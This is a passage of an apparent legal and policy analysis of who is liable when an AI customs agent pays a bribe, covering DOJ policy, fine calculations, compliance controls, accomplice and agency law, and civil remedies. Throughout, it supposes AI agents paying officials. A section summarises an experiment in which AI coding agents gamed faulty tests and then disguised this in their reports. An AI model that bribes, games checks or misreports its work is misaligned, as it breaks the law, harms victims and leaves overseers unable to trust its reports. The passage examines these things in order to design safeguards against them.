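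If prosecutors do investigate, the manual gives them eleven factors to consider when deciding whether to charge the company. One is the quality of the company's compliance programme at the time of the offence and at the time of the charging decision. Prosecutors ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company gives it enough resources and applies it in good faith, and whether it works in practice. The manual notes that good programmes sometimes fail, but warns against a mere "paper program". A ban on bribes in an AI agent's instructions would be close to a paper program if the agent also had an unrestricted payment tool.

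### The 2026 enforcement policy

On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department released its first corporate enforcement policy for the whole department. It covers all corporate criminal cases except certain antitrust ones and, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026), has three tiers:

1. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reported its crime, cooperated fully and put things right promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances.
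2. A company that did the rest but whose good-faith report didn't qualify, or that has aggravating circumstances, gets a non-prosecution agreement, a contract under which prosecutors bring no charges if it keeps to the terms. The agreement lasts less than three years and involves no outside monitor. The fine is 50% to 75% below the bottom of the range in the federal Sentencing Guidelines. Particularly egregious or multiple aggravating circumstances rule this out.
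3. In all other cases, prosecutors choose the type of settlement. The company can get at most 50% off its fine, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) explains.

A company in the top tier pays no fine, but must still give up its profits and compensate victims where appropriate, according to the National Law Review.

According to Davis Polk, a report qualifies only if the company makes it in good faith, to the right part of the department, and reasonably soon after learning of the misconduct. The department must not already know about the misconduct, no leak or investigation can be imminent, and the company must not have had a prior duty to disclose. If an internal whistleblower has raised the matter, the company can still qualify by reporting as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days.

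A company that uses an AI agent may struggle to meet these conditions, because other companies may hold evidence of the bribe. If the developer noticed the importer's agent haggling with the officer and told prosecutors, the importer's own report would probably come too late for the top tier. It is also unclear when a company "learns" of a bribe recorded only in a log that nobody has read. The natural answer is that it learns when a person reads the log.

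Aggravating circumstances include serious harm, egregious or widespread misconduct, and a criminal case against the company, either within the past five years or at any time for similar misconduct. A single bribe is not widespread misconduct. But a manager's corrupt instruction to an AI agent could affect every shipment the company makes, whereas the same instruction to one clerk would affect only that clerk's work.

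Balt, a French maker of medical devices, was the first company to benefit from the policy. An executive at its US subsidiary and a consultant allegedly bribed a doctor at a state-owned French hospital between about 2017 and 2023 to get the hospital to buy Balt's products. They allegedly disguised the money as consulting fees and bonuses, and used sham contracts and fake invoices. Willkie's *DOJ declines to prosecute medical device company Balt for FCPA violations* (2026) puts the bribes at about $602,000. Balt reported the scheme before finishing its internal investigation, disciplined staff, ended the business relationships involved and improved its controls. The Justice Department (2026) announced on 19 March that it had declined to prosecute Balt, which gave up about $1.2 million. A grand jury had indicted the two men earlier that month.

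Balt could give prosecutors two people to charge, which is much of what they want from such a deal. An importer whose AI agent had devised a bribe by itself could hand over only logs. That shouldn't disqualify the importer, because full cooperation means disclosing the relevant facts, whether or not they incriminate anyone.

A company can qualify for the top tier with a compliance programme it builds after the bribe, as long as the programme is effective by the time the company has put things right. Having one already helps mainly because it may uncover the bribe before anybody else reports it.

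### A fine for the $8,000 bribe

If the importer is convicted, the judge starts from the Sentencing Guidelines, which are advisory. The broker case is the best example because the broker's guilt can make the importer guilty even though nobody on the importer's staff knew about the bribe. This example assumes that the broker was the importer's legal agent and that prosecutors have proved the link to obtaining or retaining business.

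The calculation starts with an offence level, which is 12 for bribery by someone who isn't a public official. The level rises with the bribe or the benefit from it, whichever is larger. Here the larger is the $60,000 saving in duty. Until November 2026, a benefit of more than $40,000 added six levels, for a total of 18. A table converts the level into a base fine, which was $600,000 for level 18. The company's profit would replace that figure only if it were larger.

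The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) describes changes to both tables, which took effect on 1 November. Criminal Legal News (2026) reports that amounts throughout the Guidelines rose by between about 18% and 58%. If the $40,000 threshold rose with inflation, it would now be about $55,000, so the importer's $60,000 should still add six levels. The base fine for level 16 rose from $300,000 to $400,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Sentencing Commission Refines Federal Punishment Rules for Clarity* (2026). The same increase of a third would bring the base fine for level 18 to about $800,000, and the figures below use that estimate. If $60,000 now adds only four levels, all those figures halve. If the judge decides that the customs officer held a "sensitive position", the level rises by four and the base fine roughly triples.

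The judge then multiplies the base fine by a factor that depends on a culpability score. The score starts at 5, and an effective compliance programme takes off 3 points. Prompt self-reporting, with full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility, takes off 5. Cooperation and acceptance without self-reporting take off 2. The fine is 1 to 2 times the base at a score of 5, 0.6 to 1.2 times at 3, 0.4 to 0.8 times at 2, and 0.05 to 0.2 times at 0 or below.

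| What the importer did | Fine without a programme | Fine with an effective programme |
|---|---|---|
| Did not report or cooperate | $800,000 to $1.6 million | $320,000 to $640,000 |
| Cooperated after prosecutors found the bribe | $480,000 to $960,000 | $40,000 to $160,000 |
| Reported the bribe promptly and cooperated | $40,000 to $160,000 | $40,000 to $160,000 |

The judge would add any profit from the bribe that the importer had not already given up.

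A compliance programme reduces the fine by the largest percentage for a company that cooperates but did not self-report the bribe. The reduction is more than 80%, compared with 60% for a company that neither cooperates nor self-reports. The programme does not change the fine range for a company that self-reported promptly, because self-reporting already brings the score down to zero.

The enforcement policy can reduce these amounts further. If the importer met all the conditions for the top tier, it would pay no fine. Suppose instead that it cooperated and reported in good faith, but prosecutors already knew about the bribe and the report came too late for credit under the Guidelines. The second tier would then take 50% to 75% off the bottom of the range, leaving a fine of $120,000 to $240,000 without a programme, or $10,000 to $20,000 with one.

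A company loses the three points for its programme if it learns of the offence and unreasonably delays reporting it. The programme column in the table therefore assumes that the importer did not unreasonably delay reporting a bribe it knew about. The company also usually loses the points if a senior executive took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. It still keeps them if the compliance staff report directly to the board and were not involved, the programme found the offence before outsiders did, and the company promptly reported it.

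If the person involved was less senior but had substantial authority, the Guidelines presume that the programme was ineffective, and the company has to show that it was effective. The importer would probably face this presumption if a manager ordered the bribe, and perhaps if a manager ignored warnings. Automation makes the presumption more likely to apply, for the same reason it can make a fairly junior person a senior manager under British law.

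### What prosecutors ask about AI

Prosecutors use the Criminal Division's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* to help assess programmes. A September 2024 revision added questions about AI. It appears to be the latest version, although the manual's section on compliance programmes, which the department updated in January 2026, still refers to the March 2023 version.

Under the 2024 guidance, prosecutors ask how a company assesses the effect of AI on its ability to obey criminal law, and whether it manages that risk along with its other business risks. They ask what controls ensure that the AI is reliable, lawful and used only for its intended purposes, and how the company prevents insiders from misusing it. They also ask how the company trains its staff, who is accountable for the AI, what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess the AI, and how quickly the company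 can detect and correct the AI's bad decisions.

Most of these questions suit a company whose staff make the decisions with some help from AI. A check that staff use the AI only for its intended purpose would not have caught the importer's agent, which paid the officer while doing its intended job of clearing goods. Training staff to use AI properly also has little effect on payments that no employee sees. If the importer never measured how often its clerks paid bribes, it has no human baseline to compare its agent with.

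The guidance defines AI to include systems that run without human oversight, and its question about correcting bad decisions applies directly to the importer. But the guidance has no specific questions about what an AI agent may spend without approval, whom it may pay, or who checks the agent after the developer updates the model.

The rest of the manual also assumes human wrongdoers. It explains the focus on individuals by saying that a corporation "can act only through individuals", and it tells prosecutors to consider discipline, bonuses and whether employees feel able to raise concerns. Cutting bonuses wouldn't work on an AI agent. The nearest equivalent to discipline after a bribe would be to withdraw the agent's access to the bank account, find out why it paid, fix the cause and retest the agent.

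The department has since set up a task force to coordinate its work on AI. Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement* (2026) explains that Attorney General Todd Blanche created it in a memorandum of 13 October and that the department announced it on 5 November. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) The task force targets misuse of AI by foreign states, by international criminal organisations, and by people or companies engaged in fraud. If the task force asks, prosecutors will notify it when they open AI-related investigations and before they bring charges or settle.

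The memorandum puts no new compliance duties on companies and, according to Sidley, does not single out bribery. But Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss said the department should make sure companies have "vigorous internal controls" so that the technology behaves as intended. If the importer settled its case, the task force might want to help decide which controls the importer had to adopt.

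### Measures for an AI agent

The measures below would reasonably answer the questions about design, resources and results. No US authority has endorsed this list for AI agents. The developer controls only the model, so most of the work falls to the builder and the deployer.

| Measure | Developer | Builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | Cannot set them | Builds them into the payment tool | Chooses the amounts |
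| Human approval of payments to officials | Cannot require it for each payment | Makes the tool wait for approval | Chooses who approves |
| Checks on recipients | Cannot check them | Connects the tool to a list of approved payees | Keeps the list accurate |
| Retained logs | Can keep records of the model's use if it hosts the model | Records messages, payments and approvals | Decides how long to keep them and who reads them |
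| Tests before release and after updates | Tests the model and announces updates | Tests the whole agent | Tests it with its own instructions and typical shipments |
| A person who answers for the agent | Names a contact for safety problems | Names a contact for faults in the agent | Appoints a manager who can switch it off |

Requiring human approval for payments to officials only works if the payment tool can recognise an official. It can't rely on the AI agent's description, since an agent that pays a bribe may call it a handling fee. A better rule is to require approval for every payee who is not on the approved list. Ordinary duty payments would still go through automatically, because the customs authority's official account would be on the list, but a payment to an officer's personal account would need approval.

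If an agent's spending limit is $1,000 per payment, it can still send $8,000 in eight instalments. A monthly limit for each payee would prevent that.

Neither control prevents the agent from offering a bribe. If a manager tells the agent to offer the officer $8,000 and it sends the email, blocking the transfer comes too late, because the FCPA also bans offers. The builder could make the scaffold check messages to customs offices and hold any that mention a payment until a human has read them. This would delay some harmless messages about duties and fees.

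The importer should keep its logs for at least six years, the time limit for charging an accounting crime. The logs should include whatever the agent sends through messaging apps, since it may well use one to talk to an officer. Under the department's manual, prosecutors should check whether companies preserve business messages on such apps.

The developer's 100 test runs are too few. If an agent pays a bribe in 0.2% of shipments, which is one a year for an importer with 500 annual shipments, 100 tests have an 82% chance of showing no bribes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 1,500 tests. Simulated shipments cost little to run, so a builder could run that many after each update, but the simulations would have to include officers who ask for money. The importer could run a smaller set with its own instructions, mainly to check whether they make bribery more likely.

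The manager responsible for the agent needs access to its logs and enough authority to stop it. The importer should avoid basing this manager's bonus only on lower duty bills, because that would give the manager a reason not to ask how the agent reduced them.

### A sentence that stopped AI agents from cheating

Wording the agent's instructions well is another step that takes little effort. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, October 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents had to write 20 small computer programs. Each task came with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Under the instructions, the agents had to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but a task counted as accepted only when all the tests passed, so they could not succeed honestly.

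Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. The other five models cheated in 65% to 100% of their runs, mostly by making their program give the wrong answer that the faulty test expected. The researchers then added one sentence telling the agents that the specification took priority over a conflicting test, and that they should leave the test failing and explain the conflict in their report. They followed it with a reassurance that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. No model cheated in the 280 runs with this addition, while the five models that had cheated before had done so in 88% of the comparable runs. Once the priority was clear, telling the agents that they had already failed repeatedly made no difference.

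A warning that a human auditor would review every change worked less well. It cut GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate from 97% to 75% and Kimi K3's from 95% to 43%, but had little or no effect on the other three models. This suggests that an importer should tell its agent what to do when an officer asks for money, not just warn it that somebody will read the logs.

The experiment also gives reasons not to rely on what an agent says. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, yet it cheated in 86% of its main coding runs. A builder should therefore test whether an agent pays a simulated officer instead of asking whether it would. In the 467 runs where agents cheated, they recognised the conflict in their reasoning 97% of the time but explained it clearly in their reports only 30% of the time. Some reports used neutral phrases such as "calibration expectation" for a deliberately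 wrong answer, much as a bookkeeper might record a bribe as a handling fee. An importer that read only its agent's summaries could miss a bribe recorded in the full logs.

A similar instruction for the customs agent might say that the ban on paying officials takes priority over low duty and fast clearance, and that if an officer asks for money, the agent should leave the shipment where it is and tell a named manager. Nobody appears to have tested such an instruction against bribery. Ozer and Nti added theirs after the main experiment and describe the result as exploratory. They tested it only 40 times on each model, so any one model's true rate of cheating could be as high as about 9%.

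The coding tasks were also easier than customs work because the researchers knew exactly which conflict the agents would face and wrote a sentence to resolve it. An importer can anticipate an officer who asks for cash but may not think of one who recommends a particular broker or wants a job for a cousin. Explicit prohibitions worked less well in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect outside the coding tasks. The sentence is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but the importer would still need the limits in the payment tool.

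## When the developer or builder can be held liable

The importer can limit what its AI agent spends, but other companies trained the model and wrote the scaffold. Prosecutors might charge those companies with helping someone else commit bribery. They might also argue that a builder that runs the agent is the importer's legal agent, and that the FCPA therefore covers it directly. People who lost money because of the bribe could try to sue the developer or builder. None of these routes is easy, and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that liability for AI agents has fundamental gaps, especially for model developers.

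### Helping someone else commit bribery

US federal law punishes anyone who "aids and abets" a crime as if they had committed it themselves. Prosecutors must prove that the helper did something to further the crime and intended it to succeed, and that someone else committed it. When an AI agent pays a bribe unprompted, no person has committed the crime, so neither the builder nor the developer can be an accomplice.

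If a manager or a broker is guilty, the argument is about what the supplier intended. LexPlug's *Rosemond v. United States* summarises a 2014 Supreme Court decision about a drug deal at which somebody fired a gun. Helping with any part of the crime was enough, provided the helper intended the whole crime, including the use of the gun. The Court held that someone who takes an active part, and learns about the gun early enough to back out, has that intention.

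A developer could be at risk if its staff read a transcript in which the importer's manager orders the agent to bribe the officer, and the developer keeps supplying the model, which then writes the offer. A prosecutor could argue that this is active participation with advance knowledge. The developer would reply that it gave the importer the same service as every other customer, and two later civil cases strongly support that reply.

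In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack sued social media companies that allegedly knew ISIS supporters were using their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court ordered the suit dismissed because the companies had treated ISIS supporters like their billion-plus other users and had at most "stood back and watched".

Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim against seven American gunmakers. Congress has barred most suits over the criminal misuse of guns, so Mexico had to show that the companies had aided illegal sales by gun dealers. It accused them of supplying dealers they knew to be corrupt, failing to police their distribution, and designing guns to appeal to drug cartels. Justice Kagan had little doubt that some dealers made illegal sales and that the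 gunmakers knew it. But the gunmakers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico had identified neither the corrupt dealers nor any particular illegal sale. Failing to police independent dealers was an omission, which rarely counts as aiding a crime.

The supply chain for AI agents is similar. The developer supplies builders, who supply importers, and it knows from its tests that some agents will probably pay bribes. Not adding a safeguard against bribery would also be an omission. The comparison is weaker for a developer that hosts its model. A gunmaker can't see how a gun is used after selling it, but a hosting developer runs the model for every message and can cut off a customer. This makes it easier to show that the developer knew about a particular crime and did something that helped it, but prosecutors would still have to show that the developer wanted the bribe to succeed.

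The Court went further in March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*, a copyright case. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that Cox kept supplying internet access to accounts that copyright owners had repeatedly flagged for illegal downloads. A jury awarded music companies $1 billion, but the Court overturned the verdict. It held that a service provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it, and that knowing which customers were breaking the law is not enough.

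A developer that knows about a planned bribe and keeps helping is at more risk than *Cox* alone would suggest. The Copyright Act has no general rule on liability for other people's infringement, so judges developed one, and the Court was reluctant to extend it. By contrast, Congress wrote aiding and abetting into the criminal code. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but thought the majority had no good reason to rule out ordinary aiding-and-abetting liability even in copyright cases.

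### Facts that would make a supplier an accomplice

Suppliers sometimes become accomplices. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor, John Tate. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the pharmacy that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source, but the pharmacy gave Tate discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods.

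Just Security contrasts two more recent prosecutions. Staff at the classified advertising site Backpage edited prostitution advertisements to remove explicit wording, coached advertisers on getting past the site's own rules, and tried to win a competitor's customers when it left the market. The main charges were under a law that requires intent similar to that for aiding and abetting. Two of the site's officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more, one of them only of money laundering. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after several official warnings, but it shipped them as it shipped everything else. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. UPS had already paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, so a supplier with a good defence may still have to pay.

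Suppose the builder of the customs agent advertises it as a tool for "getting shipments through". That slogan alone would prove little, because honest importers also want their shipments to get through. Mexico made a similar argument about pistols with Spanish names and pictures from Mexican history, and the Court replied that law-abiding buyers might like them too. The slogan would be much more damaging if the sales demonstration showed the agent paying an officer, or if the builder's support staff told importers to record such payments as handling fees. A setting that hid payments to officers from the importer's auditors would be even stronger evidence against the builder, because it has hardly any honest use.

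A developer that sells a general-purpose model is less directly involved in the crime, but it could become more involved by tailoring the model to bribery. It would do so if a builder asked for a version that no longer refused to pay officials and the developer supplied it knowing why.

| Version | Whose crime the supplier could have helped | Evidence that would point to intent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | The manager's | The builder's staff raised the payment limit after the manager explained what the money was for |
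| Ignored warnings | The manager's, if switching off the alerts was part of a crime | The builder disabled the alerts so that the bribes could continue |
| Unprompted | Nobody's | None, because there is no crime to help |
| Broker | The broker's | The builder put the broker on its recommended list because the broker paid officers |

The Justice Department has also signalled restraint toward developers. Just Security quotes an August 2025 speech in which Matthew Galeotti said that developers of "neutral tools" without criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of those tools. He was talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but added that the law is technology neutral. Like his remarks on collective knowledge, this is a policy that a later administration could change.

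### Whether the builder is the importer's legal agent

The FCPA also covers the legal agents of listed and American companies. Agency may determine whether the law covers a foreign builder, but it makes little difference for an American builder, which is already covered as a domestic concern. Agency also affects the importer's liability, because the importer can be guilty of a crime that its legal agent commits.

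The leading FCPA decision on agency concerns Lawrence Hoskins, a manager at the French power company Alstom. An American subsidiary of Alstom hired two consultants to bribe Indonesian officials for a $118 million power station contract. Hoskins worked in Paris for another part of Alstom, and allegedly helped select the consultants and approve their payments. He was not American and did not enter the US while working on the scheme, so prosecutors had to show that he was the American subsidiary's legal agent. A jury convicted him, but the trial judge acquitted him on the FCPA charges.

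In *United States v. Hoskins* (2022), a divided Second Circuit upheld that acquittal. The main question was whether the American subsidiary controlled him. The subsidiary gave him instructions, and he asked for its approval before offering a consultant better terms. But it had not hired him, could not fire him and had no say in his pay, and he had no authority to sign contracts for it. The majority concluded that he had worked with the subsidiary but was not under its control.

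If the builder runs the customs agent on its own servers and sells the importer a clearance service, it looks more like a legal agent than Hoskins did. The importer chose the builder, pays it and can end the contract, and the builder's software files papers in the importer's name. But the builder serves many customers and decides how its software works, and the importer probably could not inspect the software.

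A court has already let a similar claim go ahead against a software vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software and got none of them. One rejection came within an hour of his applying at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday for discrimination, rather than the employers. US employment discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that this could include Workday. The court reasoned that, if the allegations were true, employers had delegated rejecting applicants to Workday, and it made no difference that software did the rejecting.

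Judge Rita Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. Without agency liability, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The equivalent for bribery would be a builder that secretly designs its AI agent to bribe customs officers. The builder's staff would have the corrupt intent that is missing when an agent pays a bribe unprompted. If the builder were also the importer's legal agent, the importer could be guilty of bribery because of a plan it knew nothing about.

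Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends Lin's approach and tries to set its limits. Chang treats a vendor as an agent if its software rejects applicants before a human sees them, but as a tool provider if it only supplies a database without ranking anyone. If the software only makes recommendations, the vendor's status depends on whether recruiters consider them or almost always accept them. Chang argues that customers keep enough control for the vendor to be their agent because they can cancel the contract, change the settings, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. By the same reasoning, a builder whose software only drafts payments would be providing a tool, unless the importer's staff approved every draft without reading it. A developer that only publishes a model for others to run would not be an agent, because nobody has delegated anything to it.

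This approach is harder to apply to bribery. Lin treated the customers' lack of tight control over Workday as a reason to hold Workday separately liable, whereas the Second Circuit treated a lack of control as a reason to acquit Hoskins. The difference may come from the statutes, since courts read discrimination laws broadly to protect workers, while prosecutors in a criminal case must prove agency beyond a reasonable doubt. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination also failed. His surviving claims concern the software's effect, regardless of what Workday intended, and bribery law has no equivalent to such claims. Even if the builder is a legal agent, prosecutors must still show that someone at the builder wanted the officer to misuse his position.

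No court has found that Workday discriminated. In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July Workday lost its bid for an immediate appeal on part of the age discrimination claims (Law360 case tracker, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

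### Foreign builders and developers

Prosecutors had first tried to charge Hoskins as an accomplice and conspirator. Justia's *United States v. Hoskins* (2018) summarises the Second Circuit's earlier ruling that they could not bring those charges against people the FCPA does not cover. Suppose a Singapore company with no US listing builds the customs agent and knowingly helps the importer's manager bribe the officer. Under that ruling, the company would avoid FCPA charges unless it was the importer's legal agent or did something towards the bribe on US territory. An American builder that gave the same help could not use this defence.

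It is unclear whether running the agent on a rented server in Virginia would count as acting on US territory. The 2018 ruling doesn't bind courts outside the Second Circuit, and a federal trial judge in Chicago declined to follow it in 2019. Prosecutors may also be able to charge other crimes in some cases. Hoskins's money laundering convictions survived, and the trial judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison.

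A foreign developer usually faces less risk of liability than a foreign builder. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download may never learn that the importer exists, so it would be hard to show that the developer acted under the importer's control or meant to help the importer's manager.

### Who could sue over the bribe

Civil claims look more promising, because many do not require intent. But US courts have held that the FCPA gives private parties no right to sue, so anyone who lost money because of the $8,000 bribe needs another legal basis.

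The most obvious victim is the foreign treasury, which lost $60,000 in duty. Its simplest remedy is to bill the importer. Suing an American builder or developer in a US court would be harder, because US courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' tax claims. In 2001, the Second Circuit applied this rule when it rejected Canada's suit against tobacco companies for taxes lost to cigarette smuggling.

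An honest competitor may also have lost business to an importer that could charge less because of the bribe. A steel seller made a similar complaint under the federal racketeering law in *Anza v. Ideal Steel* (2006), accusing a rival of evading sales tax and using the savings to cut its prices. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the state was the direct victim and the rival could have cut its prices for many other reasons. A losing bidder has a stronger claim if the bribe decided who won. In *Bridge v. Phoenix Bond* (2008), the Court let bidders sue under the same law when others had cheated them out of their share of an auction. But racketeering claims require a pattern of crimes, so they wouldn't work against a supplier that had only been careless.

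The importer's shareholders lose money if it pays penalties or its share price falls. They could sue its directors on the importer's behalf for poor oversight, or claim that the importer misled investors. They would not normally have their own claim against the builder or developer, because the law treats the loss from a faulty product as the importer's. The importer is therefore a likely claimant against the builder or developer, particularly in the unprompted case, where it may have to pay for an investigation and an accounting settlement even though it committed no bribery.

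### Negligence and product liability

A claimant in negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a loss that the law recognises. Negligence fits the unprompted case fairly well. The developer's test results help show that it could have foreseen bribes, and a builder that let the payment tool send $8,000 to an unknown payee was arguably careless.

Courts are reluctant to make a careless company pay for purely financial losses to people it has no contract with, because such losses can spread almost without limit. If the honest competitor could sue over a lost sale, its suppliers could try to sue over their lost orders. Exceptions include careless statements that someone relies on. Just Security describes a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after a passenger relied on its chatbot's wrong information about bereavement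 fares. The importer's competitor, by contrast, would not have relied on anything the builder or developer told it.

Product liability has the same limit. It can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness, but in the US it generally covers only injuries and damage to other property. Courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot, but that suit was over a teenager's death.

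The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of the model inside an AI agent. Claimants don't have to prove fault, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. The competing importer and the treasury cannot claim because they are not individuals. A shareholder may be an individual, but a fall in share value is a purely financial loss. The directive might help if a bribe let an unsafe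 heater skip inspection and the heater burned down somebody's house. Even then, the homeowner would have a much simpler claim against the heater's manufacturer. National law can still allow claims for financial loss, but claimants would then usually have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed another directive to make fault easier to prove when AI causes harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What California's AB 316 changes

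California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants in civil claims from blaming an AI system's autonomy. It covers the developer, the builder and the importer.

The statute removes one defence without creating a new basis for liability. If the honest competitor sues the developer in California, the developer can't defend itself by arguing that the model decided by itself to pay the bribe. The competitor still has to show that the developer owed it a duty, was careless, and caused it a recoverable loss. The statute expressly leaves other defences open, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The developer could therefore argue that the builder caused the loss by adding an unrestricted payment tool, and the builder could argue that the importer should have checked its payees.

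The defence that AB 316 bans may be hard to tell from one it permits. A developer can't argue that the model acted on its own, but it can argue that it could not have foreseen what the model would do, and in the unprompted case both arguments rest on much the same facts. Evidence about foreseeability will probably matter more than how the defence is worded. A developer that had seen two bribes in 100 customs tests would find it difficult to argue that a third was unforeseeable. AB 316 would make the most difference if a court were otherwise inclined to treat the AI agent's decision as breaking the chain of causation, much as a stranger's unexpected crime sometimes does.

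### The FTC's inquiries into developers

The FTC can act without a claimant who has lost money. It holds companies responsible for their AI, and has applied that view to developers as well as deployers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

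These investigations have not established that anyone broke the law, and nothing in the reports concerns bribery. But the FTC's power over deceptive claims could matter to the developer in the example. If the developer saw its model make two corrupt payments in tests and then advertised that the model never makes them, the advertisement would be false even if no importer's agent ever paid an officer. A developer that published the test results would be much safer. The FTC would have more trouble showing that releasing a model with a 2% bribery rate was itself an unfair practice, because the statute requires substantial injury to consumers, and the direct victim of a customs bribe is a foreign treasury.

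### Contracts and insurance

Contracts will often decide which company pays. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a particular risk. Chang regards negotiated indemnities as the normal way to divide the cost of a vendor's liability, and points out that Workday already negotiates them with its more than 10,000 business customers. An importer could ask the builder to cover any losses if the AI agent pays an official without instructions, and the builder could ask the developer for a similar promise.

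Suppliers usually limit the indemnities they give. Suppose the builder charges $2,000 a month and caps its liability at a year's fees, or $24,000. The importer spends $400,000 on lawyers and accountants after its agent pays a bribe unprompted, then settles with the SEC for about $190,000, in line with the settlements by Helmerich & Payne and Moog. Even if the builder accepted full responsibility, the importer would recover only about 4% of its costs. A higher cap would help only if the builder could afford to pay. An indemnity also doesn't bind outsiders, so a treasury or competitor with a good claim could still sue either company.

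The importer can't pass some costs on to the builder. Courts generally won't enforce a promise to protect someone from the consequences of a crime they committed deliberately, so the importer couldn't expect the builder to pay for a bribe that the importer's own manager had ordered. Companies that settle with the SEC also usually have to promise not to recover a civil penalty from an insurer or anyone else. In the example, that promise would prevent the importer from recovering the penalty of roughly $130,000, but not the cost of the investigation.

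Insurance has similar limits. Policies for directors and officers often pay for lawyers until a final judgment establishes deliberate wrongdoing, and professional liability policies can cover a builder whose mistakes cost its customers money. Both normally exclude deliberate crimes, and many US states don't allow insurance against criminal fines. A bribe should be easier to insure if the agent paid it without being told to, since nobody at the company intended it. But insurers have started to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injuries and property damage, so similar exclusions in professional liability policies would matter more to the builder.

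The FCPA also bars a company from paying, "directly or indirectly", any fine that a court imposes on its officers, employees or legal agents for bribery. The importer therefore couldn't pay a convicted manager's fine or give the manager a special bonus to cover it. The ban doesn't apply to legal fees, so the importer could still pay for the manager's defence.

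## Whether these rules reward companies for building safeguards

A company that looks only at its finances will build a safeguard against bribery if the safeguard costs less than the penalties it is likely to prevent. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to estimate those penalties in a 1968 article on crime, which is to multiply the chance of punishment by its size. In his model, people break the law when they expect to gain more than this expected penalty. The model leaves out conscience, so it describes many people badly, but it is a reasonable guide to how a company might set its compliance budget.

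### Why a fixed fine can discourage monitoring

Suppose the importer is liable for every bribe its AI agent pays, regardless of what its staff knew or how careful they were. The agent has a 2% chance of paying a bribe on each shipment, the authorities punish 10% of bribes, and the fine is $1 million. The expected penalty is 2% × 10% × $1 million, or $2,000 per shipment. The fine is realistic for a company that didn't cooperate, but the 10% is invented, because nobody knows how many bribes go undetected.

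The importer's staff could read the agent's logs and question odd payments. This would prevent some bribes but produce evidence of the others. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showed in 1994 that strict corporate liability (liability regardless of fault) can discourage monitoring for this reason. If monitoring halves the number of bribes but raises the chance of punishment to 50%, the expected penalty rises to $5,000. A larger fine would make this worse, since doubling it would double the expected penalty both with and without monitoring and widen the gap between them.

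In 1997, Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed keeping the company liable but cutting its penalty if it monitors its staff and reports what it finds. With a 75% cut, the $5,000 would become $1,250.

Besides monitoring, the importer could block payments to anyone not on an approved list. If that cut the chance of a bribe to 0.2% and left the chance of punishment at 10%, the expected penalty would be only $200. The last column of the table assumes that monitoring halves the number of bribes the block lets through.

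| Per shipment | No safeguard | Monitoring | Payment block | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bribe | 2% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Chance of punishment for each bribe | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Expected penalty with a fixed fine | $2,000 | $5,000 | $200 | $500 |
| Expected penalty with 75% off for monitoring and reporting | $2,000 | $1,250 | $200 | $125 |

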